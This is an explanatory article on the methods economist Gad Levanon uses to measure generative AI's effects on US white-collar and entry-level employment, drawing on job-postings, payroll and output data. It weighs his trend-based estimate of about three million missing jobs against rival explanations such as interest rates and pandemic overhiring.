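# How Gad Levanon measures AI's effects on jobs with job-postings and employment data

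## The question Levanon asks and the data that can answer it

Gad Levanon is an economist who studies the US labor market, including how generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code and images) affects jobs. He is chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research organization. He told Avionté, a staffing-software company, that he co-founded the institute with Matt Sigelman. Before that he spent many years at The Conference Board, a business research group. According to his Burning Glass Institute staff biography, *Gad Levanon*, he founded the Labor Market Institute there and led Help Wanted OnLine, a program that tracks online job ads.

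He publishes in Institute reports, such as a 2025 one on young graduates, and on Substack, but he told the podcast Career Education Report in 2026 that almost everything he does ends up on LinkedIn. He still uses job advertisements in his work, but the two measurements he has documented most fully, both from 2026, are based on US government statistics.

### Employment compared with what it would have been

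In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon asks whether employment differs from what it would have been without generative AI. Arguments about AI and work are usually about whether employment in some occupation or industry is falling. Answering Levanon's question requires a counterfactual, an estimate of employment without the change under study.

The two questions can have different answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose an occupation employed 100,000 people in 2022, had been growing by 2 percent a year, and employs 103,000 in 2026. It has grown, but four more years at 2 percent would have brought it to about 108,200. It is about 5,200 jobs short of that trend, and AI may account for some or all of the shortfall. Now suppose another occupation had been shrinking by 2 percent a year since long before AI, and went from 100,000 to 92,200 over the same period. It lost nearly 8,000 jobs,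 but its earlier trend would have produced the same loss.

Nobody can observe the 108,200 benchmark. If growth in the first occupation was going to slow to 1 percent anyway, the right benchmark is about 104,100 and the gap shrinks to 1,100. Whatever its size, the gap includes the effects of everything that changed after 2022, not just AI. Both problems apply to Levanon's estimate that US white-collar industries are about three million jobs short of their earlier trend.

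### Jobs that never opened

Levanon thinks most of those missing jobs are positions that employers never opened or never refilled after someone left. A manager can decide not to hire quarter after quarter without laying anyone off, so layoff counts don't include these jobs.

Such a change appears in job advertisements before it appears in employment. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, loses 10 a month to resignations and retirement, and advertises and fills 12 positions a month, so it grows by 24 people a year. If it cuts its advertising to 9 positions a month, its postings fall by a quarter at once, but its payroll shrinks by only one person a month, which is hard to see in any monthly statistic. After a year it has 988 employees instead of 1,024, without any layoffs. In practice the lag is longer, because weeks pass between advertising a job and the new employee's first day.

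Postings at the same firm can also mislead. If resignations drop from 10 a month to 7, the firm can keep growing at the same rate with 9 postings, a quarter fewer than before. So a fall in postings is an early signal that needs checking against employment data.

### What each data source counts

A job posting is an online advertisement for a vacancy. Many studies of US postings use the database of Lightcast, a company formerly called Burning Glass Technologies and distinct from the Burning Glass Institute. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes programs that copy advertisements from job boards and company websites, drawing on more than 220,000 current and historical sources worldwide. The company counts advertisements with the same title, employer and location within 60 days as one posting, and discards up to 80 percent of what it collects as duplicates. A call center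 that advertised the same job in one city every day for a year would therefore count as six postings, whether it hired one person or many.

The main attraction of Lightcast's postings data is that they are available sooner than data from any of the government sources below. According to Lightcast's overview of its data, a job ad on a site it collects from daily reaches the data within 36 hours, though a few arrive up to 14 days late, and a full month of postings is ready a few days into the next month.

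But a posting shows only that an employer intends to hire, and the job may never be filled. Employers who hire through personal contacts or promote from within may not advertise at all. Magrini (2025), in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, written for Lightcast, adds that some employers retrain existing staff for AI work without posting anything. The Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, consider the database practically complete for jobs posted online, but warn that the mix of these jobs changes over time, which makes it difficult to compare distant years. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, a benchmarking study of the United States and three other countries, found that Lightcast's data match official vacancy figures considerably more closely by region than by occupation or industry. This is a drawback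 for research on AI, where the breakdowns by occupation and industry matter most.

An entry-level posting is one that asks for little or no experience, but the cutoff differs between studies. Many postings don't say how much experience they require, and Lightcast leaves these out when a user filters by minimum experience, so a count of entry-level postings partly reflects how employers word their advertisements. Lightcast also reclassifies all its past postings every month with its newest software, so someone repeating a study can get somewhat different figures for the same period from the same query.

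The quickest source on filled jobs is Current Employment Statistics (CES), the monthly US payroll survey, which counts jobs by industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the government agency that runs it, asks about 121,000 employers how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. The first estimate appears about three weeks later. BLS's guide to methods, *Monthly Employment Situation Report*, explains that the agency revises the estimate in each of the next two months and once a year adjusts the series to match a nearly complete count from unemployment-insurance tax records, which also changes the previous five years of seasonally adjusted figures. Revisions can easily be larger than the first estimate of a month's change in jobs. On December 4,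 2026, the first estimate for November showed a loss of 6,000 jobs, while revisions took 78,000 off September and October, as PBS News reported in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

CES leaves out the self-employed, and so most freelancers. It counts someone with two jobs twice. A job cut from full-time to half-time still counts as one job in the employment series, though BLS publishes hours separately. The lack of data on occupations is a larger gap for studying AI. If an insurer replaced fifty claims clerks with fifty engineers, its employment count would not change.

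Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a US employer survey, fills that gap by counting jobs in about 830 occupations, by industry. Its figures lag because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes them once a year, and each edition pools six rounds of answers collected over three years. *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates* (May 2026) lists those rounds, and the oldest is from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was launched. Each round reaches fewer than 190,000 workplaces, for a total of about 1.1 million. BLS takes each workplace's total employment from recent tax records, but if a workplace was not sampled or did not answer, BLS estimates its mix of occupations from similar workplaces that did answer. The total number of jobs in an edition is therefore fairly current, while the breakdown by occupation blends three years of answers. If employers began cutting clerks'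 jobs abruptly in 2025, the May 2025 figures would show only a small part of the drop. OEWS also omits the self-employed, so a graphic designer who leaves a payroll to freelance looks like a lost job, and it counts part-time and full-time employees alike.

None of this shows whether an industry with fewer workers is also producing less. Levanon needs output data for that, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reports as gross domestic product by industry. It measures real value added, which is what an industry produces minus what it buys from others, adjusted for price changes. The BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* reports, for instance, that real value added in private goods-producing industries rose 4.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026. If output keeps growing while employment stalls, weak demand becomes a less convincing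 explanation for the stall.

These figures are quarterly and slow to appear, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes them with its third estimate of GDP. Those for April to June 2026 were due on September 30 (BEA, *Release Schedule*). By November 25, BEA had published only its second estimate for the third quarter, and the next release was due on December 23 (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Each fall BEA also revises about five years of past figures. The 2026 update covered most statistics from early 2021 to early 2026, nearly the whole period in dispute (BEA, 2026). Value added doesn't include a count of workers or hours. Dividing it by CES jobs gives output per job, which can fall simply because people work shorter weeks.

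Unemployment rates come from a different survey, the Current Population Survey. Each month interviewers contact about 60,000 eligible households, and BLS releases the results together with the payroll figures. The survey counts people, whereas CES counts jobs, and it includes the self-employed. It also records age and education, so researchers can use it to track young graduates as a group. It classifies people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had looked for it in the previous four weeks (people awaiting recall from a layoff need not have looked). A graduate who has given up looking is therefore left out of the unemployment rate, and one who works in a coffee shop while applying for analyst jobs counts as employed. Recent graduates are also a small part of the sample, so their unemployment rate is noisier than the national one.

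### AI exposure scores

To connect any of these numbers to AI, a researcher needs a way to tell which jobs AI could affect. Researchers usually use an AI exposure score, which rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. In a 2026 study of occupations, Levanon takes the two scores that he says much of the field relies on and tests them against actual employment growth.

One comes from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who work from human abilities. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, start with ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Crowd-sourced survey answers rate how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, *A*. The score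 of occupation *k* is then a weighted average over the abilities *j*:

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} I_{jk}}$$

*L* is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and *I* is how important it is, both from a US Department of Labor database. For example, a hypothetical job with two abilities, one with exposure 8 and a combined weight of 3 and the other with exposure 4 and a combined weight of 1, would score 7. A second version counts only language modeling. It correlates with the original at 0.979, so the two rank occupations very similarly.

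The other score, from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), is based on ratings of tasks. A task is directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Another category covers tasks that would need extra software built on the model to save that much time. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, applied these rules to lists of occupational tasks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) criticizes such scores as black boxes because they rate each task without showing how the rater reached the rating.

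Neither score forecasts job losses. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to stay neutral between AI replacing workers and AI helping them. Telemarketers top their language-modeling list, but AI could equally give them better prompts during calls or replace them with bots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which sorts occupations into exposure categories using five such sources, gives the same warning in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). It adds that the sources treat an occupation as a bundle of independent parts, and that those based on theoretical ratings assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, a level more than three years old by late 2026.

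### Other causes that could leave the same traces

Any method of measuring AI's effect on white-collar hiring has to account for other things that affected hiring as generative AI spread. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Loan volumes collapsed, so lenders needed fewer people to process loans, and more expensive borrowing gives other firms a reason to put off expansion. Economists call such a change cyclical, meaning it reverses as the economy recovers, whereas a structural change does not.

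Pandemic overhiring is harder to tell apart from AI. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 can shrink by not replacing those who leave, which produces the same unopened jobs that Levanon attributes largely to AI. Offshoring, a structural cause, can also look much like AI in US data. A bank that moves its bookkeeping abroad stops advertising those jobs in the United States and takes them off its US payroll, while its customers get the same service.

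The supply of graduates is also growing. Levanon told *Career Education Report* that the baby boomers now retiring are less likely to hold degrees than the young people replacing them, and that the share of workers with a degree has probably grown beyond what jobs require. More graduates competing for the same openings can raise their unemployment rate even if employers hire as many people as before. The household survey would show that increase, but the payroll and occupation counts might not change.

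## Reading entry-level job postings

Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues (2025), in *No Country for Young Grads*, argue that the jobs in which graduates used to start their careers are disappearing, and that AI is one of the reasons. Much of their argument about AI rests on job postings. Anyone with a database that records each posting's occupation and required experience can repeat the procedure:

1. Group the postings by occupation. Otherwise a shift in hiring from software to nursing could look like a change in what employers ask of beginners.
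2. Within each occupation, separate the postings that ask for little experience from the rest.
3. Follow the entry-level share over time.
4. Compare the change in occupations with high AI exposure scores with the change in occupations with low ones.
5. Set the result beside unemployment among young graduates, the people who would have filled those jobs.

The entry-level share is

$$s_{o,t}=\frac{J_{o,t}}{N_{o,t}}$$

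where *J* is the number of postings for occupation *o* in period *t* that fall under the experience cutoff, and *N* is the number of all postings for that occupation. Someone repeating the method has to decide whether *N* includes postings that state no requirement.

The entry-level share of job postings is more useful than a count of entry-level postings because a slump that hits junior and senior hiring equally leaves the share unchanged. The Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026), a short summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that the number of entry-level postings in New York fell by about 37 percent between 2022 and 2024. The Institute calls this a structural shift. But hiring slowed generally in those years, so the count alone doesn't show that beginners did worse than anyone else.

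### What Levanon and colleagues found

From 2018 to 2024, the entry-level share fell from 43 to 28 percent in software development, from 35 to 22 percent in data analysis, and from 41 to 26 percent in consulting. These figures come from MyPerfectResume, a résumé-building company that publicized the report. The company gives the cutoff as three years of experience or less, but On EdTech's *Many explanations are making premature analysis on recent grad unemployment* quotes the report as saying fewer than three years. The two cutoffs would produce noticeably different shares if many employers ask for exactly three years.

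MyPerfectResume adds that total postings in these fields stayed flat or grew, and that senior hiring was stable. If total software postings stayed flat, entry-level postings fell by 35 percent and all others rose by 26 percent. Senior hiring could then have been stable only if the growth came from mid-level jobs, with requirements somewhat above the entry-level cutoff. If all other postings stayed flat, entry-level postings fell by 48 percent and the total fell by about a fifth. The entry-level share is the same in both cases, so anyone using this method should publish the counts too.

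The 2018 and 2024 figures also don't show when the decline between them happened. eWeek's *AI Takes on Entry-Level Work, Leaving Millions of College Grads Without Jobs* describes a steep decline in exposed occupations since 2022, but the two figures would be the same if half the decline had happened by 2021.

According to On EdTech's account of the report, unemployment among 20-to-24-year-olds with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 5.2 percent in 2018–19 to 6.2 percent in the two years through June 2025, while rates for people with less education generally fell. Many graduates who found work were underemployed, meaning their jobs didn't require a degree. A year after graduation, 52 percent of the class of 2023 were underemployed, according to the blogger da rattler's *Young college grads face rising unemployment, underemployment* (2025).

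Newer figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York cover graduates aged 22 to 27, so they don't extend either series. University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree–now what?* gives their unemployment rate in March 2026 as 5.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for all workers. Their rate has been higher than the overall rate since 2022, something that used to be uncommon. The American Bazaar puts underemployment in this age group at nearly 43 percent in December 2025.

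Levanon and colleagues name four causes. AI is taking over many junior tasks, a change they call the "Expertise Upheaval". Employers have moved to lean staffing and cautious hiring since the pandemic. AI speeds up these changes. The supply of graduates has also outgrown demand.

They call the change structural because young degree holders' prospects worsened while the rest of the economy stayed strong. An ordinary recession would have hurt other workers too. Levanon was more specific in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, saying that employers expect AI to automate many jobs soon and so see no reason to hire and train a new graduate now, even if AI can't do the work yet.

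A falling entry-level share does not by itself show structural change, because the share can also fall and recover with the business cycle. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, cite earlier research showing that employers raise experience requirements when the labor market is weak and can lower them again when it tightens. Some of the other causes may also be temporary. Johnson (2025), summarizing the report, mentions the lingering effects of a post-pandemic hiring binge, which firms will eventually finish correcting.

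### Did the decline start too early?

The education analyst Glenda Morgan argued in the newsletter On EdTech in November 2025 that the AI explanation was "if not wrong, at least premature". Graduate hiring began to fall before generative AI was in wide use, and the report's own chart shows young graduates losing ground from the late 2010s. Morgan also thought the report relied too much on employers' anecdotes and on exposure scores, which don't show what firms have done with AI. But Morgan expected Levanon and colleagues to be right eventually about how AI will change the way people build expertise. Phil Hill, Morgan's colleague at On EdTech, agreed about the timing. Hill argued in the newsletter's *Post-Thanksgiving Follow Up* that AI has real effects on programming jobs but that financial markets matter more.

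Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) give the most detailed version of the timing objection in *Looking for the Ladder*. They analyzed more than 238 million US postings in the Lightcast database from September 2019 to August 2025 and divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou exposure score. Postings in the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

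Iscenko and Curto Millet think the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022, are the better explanation. They consider information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. These industries employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations, compared with under 2 percent of workers in the least exposed. Postings for exposed occupations also dropped more steeply in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

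They also doubt that firms could have reorganized around AI so quickly. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with data-security assurances for companies, came out only in August 2023. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

Levanon's point about expectations answers part of this, since an employer can stop hiring juniors without reorganizing anything. But it doesn't explain a decline that began in April 2022, when few employers can have been expecting ChatGPT. That timing is good reason to think something else started the decline. It helps much less to explain why entry-level hiring was still weak in 2025 or 2026, after interest rates had come down and AI had improved a great deal.

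### Different answers from the same database

A more direct test is whether junior postings have fallen further than senior ones in the same occupations. Interest rates should affect both, while AI that does junior work should mainly affect junior postings. Studies using Lightcast data have produced conflicting results.

| Study | Junior postings | Occupations | Junior relative to senior |
|---|---|---|---|
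| New York Fed | Lightcast's "junior" label | All with exposure of at least 0.2 out of 1 | No clear trend, 2018–2025 |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Lightcast's "junior" label | Most exposed fifth | Roughly parallel falls since spring 2022 |
| Westby and colleagues | Three years of experience or fewer | Software developers | Down 14–15 percent in the year after ChatGPT |

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) is an event study, which tracks the gap between two groups before and after a given date. Its exposure score, developed by the AI company Anthropic, combines what AI could do with evidence of people using it to automate tasks. The researchers first compared postings in high- and low-exposure occupations, quarter by quarter, after removing each occupation's usual level and economy-wide changes. The gap opened before 2022, showed no clear extra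 break after ChatGPT's release, and stabilized after 2023. If AI were displacing workers, the two groups should have moved together until late 2022 and then separated.

They then compared junior with senior postings within the high-exposure occupations and found no clear trend. They concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but isn't its main driver.

Westby and colleagues looked only at software developers, in the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release. They counted postings by job title, metropolitan area, month and experience level, and estimated

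$$\ln V = \alpha + \delta\,\text{Junior} + \theta\,(\text{Post}\times\text{Junior}) + \text{controls}$$

*V* is the number of postings, *Junior* marks those asking for three years of experience or fewer, and *Post* marks months from November 2022 onward. The coefficient θ measures how much junior postings changed relative to senior ones. In the simplest version it is −0.151, a relative fall of about 14 percent. Controlling for job title or location barely changes the estimate.

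Junior software postings also fell by 11 to 13 percent relative to comparable junior postings in other computer and mathematical occupations, while mechanical engineering showed no break. The comparison with other computer jobs is more convincing, because mechanical engineers weren't part of the post-pandemic technology boom and bust. But junior software postings were already losing ground to senior ones across industries from mid-2022, before ChatGPT, which suggests that AI doesn't account for the full 14 percent.

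The studies probably disagree partly because they define "junior" differently. Iscenko and Curto Millet explain that Lightcast infers its label from job titles and role descriptions. But Westby and colleagues found that employers mostly kept the titles and raised the requirements. Average required experience for software developers rose from 5.30 to 5.64 years between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, and nearly all of the increase occurred within the same job titles. If an employer advertises for a "software engineer" with four years of experience instead of two, a count based on stated years would no longer include that posting as junior, but a label inferred from the title may not change.

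The count also depends on the cutoff. Raising a requirement from three years of experience to five removes a posting from a "three years or fewer" count but doesn't affect a "fewer than three" count. Such changes are common in technology, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025). Between the second quarters of 2022 and 2025, the share of tech postings requiring at least five years rose from 37 to 42 percent, as the share requiring two to four years fell. Someone who counted only jobs requiring less than two years could have missed this shift.

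The choice of occupations can also hide an effect. A 14 percent fall among software developers might not show up in an average over every occupation above the New York Fed's threshold, especially if junior postings stayed steady in other occupations.

These differences make the studies less contradictory than their headlines suggest, but they don't justify the broadest claims about AI. Westby and colleagues' result is also small next to the change in Levanon's figures, where the entry-level share falls from 43 percent to 28 percent. Starting from 43 percent, a 14 percent fall in junior relative to senior postings would lower the share only to about 39 percent. The comparison is rough because the two cutoffs may differ and the study's main estimate covers only one year after ChatGPT, but it leaves much of the decline to other causes or later years.

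### Payroll records and the interest-rate dispute

Job postings don't show who got hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) instead uses records from the payroll company ADP, and its August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The paper attributes the gap to reduced hiring, because young workers in exposed jobs weren't leaving at a higher rate.

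Iscenko and Curto Millet, responding to an earlier version, argued that aging can produce this pattern without AI. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it stops hiring for a year but lays nobody off. Everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group loses a quarter of its members. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a decline specific to entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where differences in the age at which people start work matter less.

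Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, controlling for rate sensitivity hardly changed the estimated fall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

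Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded more on timing, attributing the falls before 2024 at least partly to factors other than AI. When they control for changes that affected each firm as a whole, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. This fits the postings evidence that something other than AI started the decline, and it also fits an AI effect that arrived later, once firms had better tools.

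Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation than interest rates. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, to about 9 points. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, could have hurt educated young workers, or AI could be best at what people learn in college. The estimate is also much smaller in government data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present their figures as an estimate of AI's causal effect.

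The widening payroll gap is compatible with the New York Fed's finding that the postings gap stabilized after 2023, because a single lasting cut in hiring can widen an employment gap for years. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 every year and all of them stay, so that it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring to 80 a year and keeps it there, the group shrinks to 380, 360, 340 and then 320 over four years before leveling off. A single cut in late 2022 would not explain a gap that was still widening well after 2026.

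### What to watch in postings

Levanon and colleagues' indicator compares the entry-level share in AI-exposed occupations with demand for senior staff. The other studies suggest a more careful reading, which involves comparing junior with senior postings within one occupation, using the years of experience that employers state, and trying more than one cutoff. Holding job titles fixed shows whether employers are asking for more experience for the same job or advertising different jobs. Comparison with a similar occupation that has low AI exposure helps rule out a general shift away from hiring beginners.

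A more decisive indicator would be whether entry-level postings recover when overall hiring does. The report doesn't set out this test, but Levanon's claim that the change is structural implies it. If total software postings returned to their 2022 level and the entry-level share stayed near 28 percent, interest rates and the hiring binge would be poor explanations for the fall. If the share climbed back toward 43 percent, most of the fall would have been cyclical. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to a depressed hiring rate, which would imply at least a partial recovery in the share. But hiring was still depressed in 2026, according to the University of Minnesota Duluth, so the test can't be applied yet.

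Even a recovery in the number of entry-level postings might not help new graduates much. A PwC analysis of more than a billion postings, reported by Fortune (2026), found that entry-level jobs in highly exposed occupations still exist but increasingly require skills that beginners don't have. Westby and colleagues found a similar shift in software, where the remaining junior postings put more weight on communication and problem solving. Knowing about AI didn't protect beginners either. Junior postings that asked for AI or machine-learning skills fell 46 percent, from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 two years later, while comparable senior postings fell 9 percent. The paper gives the junior decline as 86 percent because it divides the drop by the later number.

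## Measuring white-collar employment against its earlier trend

Levanon used payroll data to measure filled jobs instead of postings in two 2026 exercises on what he calls the white-collar core, or FIIPB (finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services). The group covers banks, insurers, software and media companies, consultants, law and accounting firms, and administrative support. Levanon says it accounts for more than 40 percent of US GDP and is the main entry point for college-educated workers.

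The employer's industry, not the worker's occupation, determines whether a job belongs to the core. The core therefore excludes a bookkeeper at a hospital but includes a janitor at a cleaning contractor, which falls under business services. In December 2019, temp agencies, building-services firms, security firms and waste companies employed 6.5 million people, about 30 percent of all jobs in professional and business services, according to BLS figures.

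### Output per employee

For decades, output and employment in the white-collar core rose together outside recessions. But according to Levanon's *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, employment peaked and edged down after 2022 while real GDP kept rising. He calculates output per employee by dividing the core's real GDP, from the BEA, by its employment, from the BLS. Growth in this ratio is roughly output growth minus employment growth. In a hypothetical example where output grows 4 percent, output per employee rises about 2 percent if employment grows 2 percent, and about 4.5 percent if employment falls 0.5 percent.

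Levanon then compares employment growth in the core with growth in the rest of the private sector, over one year and over six. The one-year rate compares the latest four quarters with the four before them, and the six-year rate compares them with the same four quarters six years earlier. His data end in the third quarter of 2025, so the baseline for the latest six-year rate is the four quarters ending in the third quarter of 2019, and both periods fall outside the pandemic.

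On the one-year measure, the core's productivity growth rose after 2022 relative to other private industries. On the six-year measure, it rose to a higher level and was still increasing, while growth elsewhere was fairly stable. An economy-wide productivity boom is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the six-year rate is poorly suited to dating the start of the change, because the six years to 2025 also include any gains from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

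Levanon calls the ratio a proxy for productivity because it counts employees rather than hours worked and because the BEA and BLS define industries slightly differently. The payroll survey also leaves out freelancers, while GDP includes their output, so a firm that replaces employees with freelancers can raise the ratio without becoming more efficient.

### The three-million estimate

In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon estimates how many people the core would employ if its earlier growth had continued. He fits a log-linear trend, which means a constant percentage growth rate, to monthly CES employment from January 2015 to December 2019:

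$$\ln E_t = a + b\,t$$

He then projects that growth forward from the actual level in December 2019:

$$E^*_t = E_{\text{Dec 2019}}\; e^{\,b\,(t-\text{Dec 2019})}, \qquad \text{gap}_t = E_t - E^*_t$$

*E* is actual employment, *E\** is the counterfactual, *t* is the month and *b* is the growth rate. The fitted growth is about 1.9 percent a year.

BLS's published levels come close to reproducing the result. In December 2019, information employed 2.882 million people, financial activities 8.809 million, and professional and business services 21.495 million, for a total of 33.19 million. By February 2026, 74 months later, growth of 1.9 percent a year would have raised the total by about 12 percent:

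$$33.19 \times 1.019^{74/12} \approx 37.27 \text{ million}$$

Actual employment that month was 34.35 million, according to BLS, so the gap is about 2.9 million jobs, or 7.8 percent. Levanon puts it at roughly 3 million, or 8 percent. The small difference probably arises because the December 2019 levels used here are the early published ones, which BLS has since revised. Anyone repeating the calculation would do better to download the current series for all the years at once.

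Professional and business services account for about 2 million of the jobs Levanon counts as missing, financial activities for 735,000 and information for 246,000. Each sector was about 8 percent below its own trend by early 2026. Levanon appears to have fitted a separate trend to each sector, because growth of 1.9 percent a year in information would have produced a gap of about 445,000 jobs.

### How much depends on the slope

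The benchmark compounds for more than six years, so a small change in the growth rate changes it substantially. At 1.5 percent a year, it reaches 36.38 million in February 2026, and the gap between it and actual employment shrinks to 2.0 million. Levanon allows for this, writing that even "a generous haircut" leaves a deficit of 2 million. The gap disappears only at a growth rate of about 0.6 percent a year.

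| Month | Actual employment | Gap at 1.9% a year | Gap at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 34.54 million | 2.0 million (5.4%) | 1.3 million (3.5%) |
| February 2026 | 34.35 million | 2.9 million (7.8%) | 2.0 million (5.6%) |
| November 2026 | 34.41 million | 3.4 million (9.0%) | 2.4 million (6.5%) |

Growth might have slowed a little even without AI. In the 12 months to January 2020, the core grew 1.7 percent, a rate that would imply a gap of about 2.5 million in February 2026. The share of private employment in professional and business services had also risen over two decades, from 14.9 percent in 2000 to a record 17.6 percent in 2022, according to ADP data reported by Fortune (2026). Levanon's projection in effect assumes that the share would have kept rising.

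A longer base period gives a smaller estimate of the job shortfall. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy*, published in February 2026, estimates that the core would have 2.3 million more workers if its 2010–2019 hiring pattern had continued. The core added an average of 569,000 jobs a year in that period, while Levanon's trend adds about 630,000 in its first year and, because it compounds, about 700,000 a year by 2026.

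Axios also seems to have defined the core more narrowly in February than in its June report, *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine*. The June article includes all "financial activities", a series that covers real estate and rental firms, and puts the core at 22 percent of US employment. The February article puts it at 20 percent, which is what BLS figures give without real estate. This difference would explain why the February article says employment peaked in November 2022 and the June article says April 2023. Employment was nearly flat around its peak, so a modest change in coverage, or a data revision, could move the peak month.

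### Is the shortfall cyclical?

Levanon gives three reasons to doubt that the business cycle explains the gap. Output in the core kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with weak demand. Employment had essentially returned to its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022, so the gap isn't left over from 2020. The gap then widened in all three sectors, even though the work in each is very different. Levanon concludes that the pattern fits a productivity shock in knowledge work, but he doesn't claim that it proves AI is the only cause.

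The main rival explanation is that firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and have been correcting since. Levanon replies that this explanation applies to technology companies, and that information, the sector closest to technology, makes up less than a tenth of the gap. He writes that banks, insurers, consultants and law firms stopped hiring even though they hadn't overhired.

Business services include a large technology industry. Computer systems design employed 2.24 million people in December 2019, compared with 2.88 million in the whole information sector, which also includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) describes the 2021–22 hiring surge in professional and business services as widely acknowledged overhiring, and dates the low point of the correction to October 2025.

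Whether the core as a whole had too many workers in late 2022 again depends on which trend is used. If 1.5 percent was the sustainable rate, employment at the end of 2022, which was on the 1.9 percent line, was about 400,000 too high. But losing those 400,000 jobs would only have brought employment down to the 1.5 percent line, and by February 2026 it was 2 million below that. Overhiring therefore probably explains some of the early decline but much less of the present gap.

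Higher interest rates are harder to rule out as a cause. Levanon points out that the core grew steadily from 2015 to 2019 through what he counts as two rounds of Federal Reserve tightening. But the Fed's policy rate reached only about 2.5 percent in those years, less than half its 2023 peak, so that period is a weak test of how the core responds to higher rates. Mortgage lending and brokering collapsed starting in 2022, according to Wolf Street. The industries that include nonbank lenders and loan brokers had about 885,000 employees before the pandemic. Losing a third of them would account for about 300,000 of the missing jobs in finance, but the 2 million missing in business services would need another explanation.

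Two groups of jobs inside the series also blur the result:

- **Temporary help.** BLS counts temps under the agency that pays them, even if they work in a warehouse or factory. Employers can cut temps quickly, so their numbers tend to follow the business cycle. Temp agencies employed 2.95 million people in December 2019 and had already stopped growing that year. Just staying at that level would have left them about 360,000 jobs short of a 1.9 percent trend by February 2026, and every temp job lost since 2019 adds to that.
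- **Real estate.** Levanon describes the financial shortfall as banking and insurance, but the series he uses includes real estate and rental firms, which made up 27 percent of it in December 2019. They were growing 2.3 percent a year just before the pandemic, compared with 1.3 percent for finance and insurance. BLS's *All Employees, Finance and Insurance* (2026) gives 6.64 million jobs without real estate in October 2026. If both parts had kept growing at those rates, finance and insurance would be about 395,000 jobs short and real estate about 300,000 short. One year of growth is a thin basis for a trend, but it suggests that a good part of the financial gap has little to do with banks or insurers.

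BLS publishes both groups separately, so it would be easy to rerun Levanon's projection without them.

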